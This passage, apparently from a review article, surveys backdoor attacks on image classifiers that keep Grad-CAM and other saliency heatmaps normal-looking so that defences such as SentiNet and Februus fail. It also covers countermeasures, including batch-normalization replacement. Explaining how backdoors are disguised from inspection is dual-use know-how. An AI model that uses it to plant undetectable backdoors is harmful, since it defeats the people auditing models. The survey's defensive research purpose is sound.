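Doan and colleagues also tried adding noise to the whole image, but noise strong enough to mislead Grad-CAM made the network ignore the trigger. For changes confined to the trigger, they relied on Chou and colleagues' finding that the region Grad-CAM highlights stays near it. For both defences, the evidence on this point therefore comes from the same single published example.

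Some researchers have planted backdoors in the explanation itself. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes early work by Viering and colleagues, who altered a network's weights to manipulate its Grad-CAM heatmaps and proposed a trigger that restores the original heatmaps. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) presents networks that give correct saliency maps for clean images, so a user who inspects only those maps has no reason to suspect a backdoor. All the common backdoor defences tried in that study failed.

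### Backdoors with normal-looking explanations

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) combined the two kinds of backdoor. The trigger changes the label but leaves the heatmap almost the same as for the clean picture. In one example, the model labels a picture of a dog "automobile" because of a small square in the corner, but the heatmap highlights the dog's head.

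A heatmap that highlights a dog's head instead of the trigger square defeats both SentiNet and Februus. SentiNet pastes the head onto other pictures, but the head doesn't cause the network to label them "automobile", so the region appears harmless. Februus repaints the head and leaves the square in place.

Noppel and colleagues ran both defences on CIFAR-10 networks, some with an ordinary backdoor and some with a disguised one. The trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel square covering 1.6% of the picture. The ranges in the table cover different versions of the disguise or different heatmap thresholds.

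| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Disguised backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| SentiNet: accuracy in telling clean and triggered pictures apart | 97.1% to 99.3% | At most 66.4% |
| Attack success rate before Februus | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success rate after Februus | 6.6% | 100% |
| Accuracy before Februus | 92.1% | 91.2% to 91.6% |
| Accuracy after Februus | 84.8% | 82.8% to 83.4% |

Guessing would correctly label a picture as clean or triggered 50% of the time. The 66.4% accuracy probably overstates SentiNet's performance, because Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier on SentiNet's measurements from both clean and triggered pictures, while SentiNet's own rule uses only clean ones. With the disguised backdoor, the suspect region hardly overlapped the trigger.

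Februus did even worse, since it lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points and did not stop a measurable share of the attacks.

These networks did not show the trade-off that Doan and colleagues reported. The original network was 91.9% accurate, and the versions disguised against Grad-CAM were 91.2% accurate, with attack success rates of at least 99.9%. The trade-off was therefore specific to the networks that Doan and colleagues trained, and a defender cannot rely on it. The two studies used different networks, pictures and training methods, so they do not show exactly why the trade-off disappeared. Noppel and colleagues' tables also omit average confidence, so low confidence might still reveal some disguised networks.

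The disguise also worked with other triggers. Networks disguised against Grad-CAM had an attack success rate of at least 99.4% when the trigger was faint noise over the whole picture or six scattered coloured pixels. In a separate experiment, Noppel and colleagues trained one network to show a different shape in the heatmap for each of four triggers, while still usually giving the correct label. A heatmap from an untrusted network can thus show something that did not affect the decision.

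The defence tests used only small CIFAR-10 images. Later work reproduced the disguise on German traffic signs, again with a 100% attack success rate, but did not test SentiNet or Februus on them.

### Locating the trigger by changing the picture

A defender can ignore gradients and look for regions that change the label when repainted, as BDMAE and TRIM do. In principle, replacing the whole trigger should remove the attacker's label, whatever the heatmap showed. However, the results given earlier for these two methods concern ordinary backdoors, so they do not measure how well either method works against backdoors built to mislead the saliency map.

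Subramanya and colleagues also tested their hidden patches with a method that doesn't use gradients. They slid a small black box over pictures and measured how much the target class's score fell at each position. Ordinary patches received 80.4% of the heat in the resulting map, while patches made to hide from Grad-CAM received 31.6%. That is still nearly four times the patch's share of the picture, but the hidden patches clearly affected this method too. A small box may cover only part of a patch, so this result is weaker evidence about methods that repaint the whole patch.

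Some defences combine gradient-free tests with a saliency map. Zhou and colleagues' evolutionary filter tests rectangles without gradients, but only around the region that Grad-CAM highlights, so a misleading heatmap could make it search the wrong place. PatchCleanser avoids this weakness because its masks cover every position.

More recent defences also rely less on finding the trigger with a heatmap. SemPurify, from 2026, processes the whole picture, so a false heatmap cannot misdirect it. Abbasi and colleagues' 2025 survey reports a trend away from purely spatial methods towards frequency analysis, unusual internal features, input purification and tests of whether a model behaves consistently. It still describes SentiNet as locating and confirming reusable physical patches. Given Noppel and colleagues' results, that description holds only if the attacker has not disguised the heatmap.

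### Comparing several explanation methods

A trigger hidden from one explanation method may still show up in another. Noppel and colleagues examined three methods: plain gradients, Grad-CAM, and Relevance-CAM, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network. Altering the explanation from one method generally did not alter the others, although attacks had a mild tendency to carry over between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM.

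Noppel and colleagues suggest that a defender could look for agreement among several saliency methods, but they did not test this. Baniecki and Biecek describe a test in which an attacker altered an image to change one method's heatmap, and the average of three other methods was more resistant. That attacker changed only the image, whereas the maker of a backdoor could train the network to mislead several methods at once. Noppel and colleagues consider this possible but leave it to future work.

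Disagreement between heatmaps is also an unreliable sign of an attack by itself. Lin and colleagues found that common methods often highlight different areas even when nobody has tried to mislead them. A defender would have to measure how much the methods disagree on clean images and flag only larger differences. Averaging the heatmaps avoids choosing that cutoff, but it can lower the trigger's score below the threshold for removal.

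### Using a second network

The defender could instead compute the heatmap with a second network from a source the attacker does not control, so that the attacker could not shape the heatmap through training. Neither Noppel and colleagues nor the later paper that proposes modifying the network's normalization as a defence tested this idea.

A clean network's heatmap may not reveal the sticker, because the network has not learned to respond to it. Its heatmap for "stop" will probably show the lettering, and its heatmap for "speed limit" is not especially likely to show the sticker. Comparing the two networks' heatmaps may not help either, since the disguised network also highlights the lettering.

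Their labels would differ, though. If the suspect network predicts "speed limit" and the second predicts "stop", the defender has a reason to reject the picture or examine it further. But a second network accurate enough to settle such disagreements could often replace the first, and a less accurate one would cause false alarms whenever it made an ordinary mistake.

### Changing the network's normalization

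Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning and Defense Against Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, tested a more direct defense against Noppel and colleagues' attack. They modified the suspect network at inference time to disable the trigger, without retraining the network or finding the trigger.

Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, which rescales the numbers in each feature map:

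z' = γ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here z is a number in the map, μ and σ² are the mean and variance stored during training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training also sets γ and β, which scale and shift the result. If γ is 3 and β is 4, a number three standard deviations above the mean becomes 13.

Kadir and colleagues found that γ and β, the learned scale and shift in the network's normalisation layers, carried part of the attack. Their defence removes both and computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. After normalisation, a value three standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.

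The defence was tested on networks whose trigger changed the predicted label but not the explanation. The ranges for CIFAR-10 cover two versions of the attack.

| Pictures | Explanation the attacker disguised | Attack success rate, before and after | Restored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 100% → 0% | 83% to 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 86% to 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain gradients | 100% → 3% to 6% | 41% to 66% |
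| German traffic signs | Grad-CAM | 100% → 0% | 95% |
| German traffic signs | Relevance-CAM | 100% → 0% | 95% |
| German traffic signs | Plain gradients | 100% → 57% | 25% |

The defence works well when the attacker disguises Grad-CAM maps. This case matters most for SentiNet and Februus, which both use Grad-CAM. The defence is much weaker when the attacker disguises plain gradients. In that case, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was low, but the network still mislabelled a third or more of the triggered pictures.

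The defence works best when the network processes more than five pictures at once, so it suits a server better than a single camera. In one test on a related attack, it still stopped nearly all attempts when the network processed one picture at a time.

Kadir and colleagues also tried other versions of the attack, but report that these reduced accuracy on ordinary test pictures enough for a user to notice. Doan and colleagues had similarly claimed that evasion has noticeable side effects, before Noppel and colleagues found an attack with smaller ones. The defence also works by replacing batch normalization, so it can't be applied to networks that don't use it. The attack works on those networks too, and Kadir and colleagues leave protecting them to future work.
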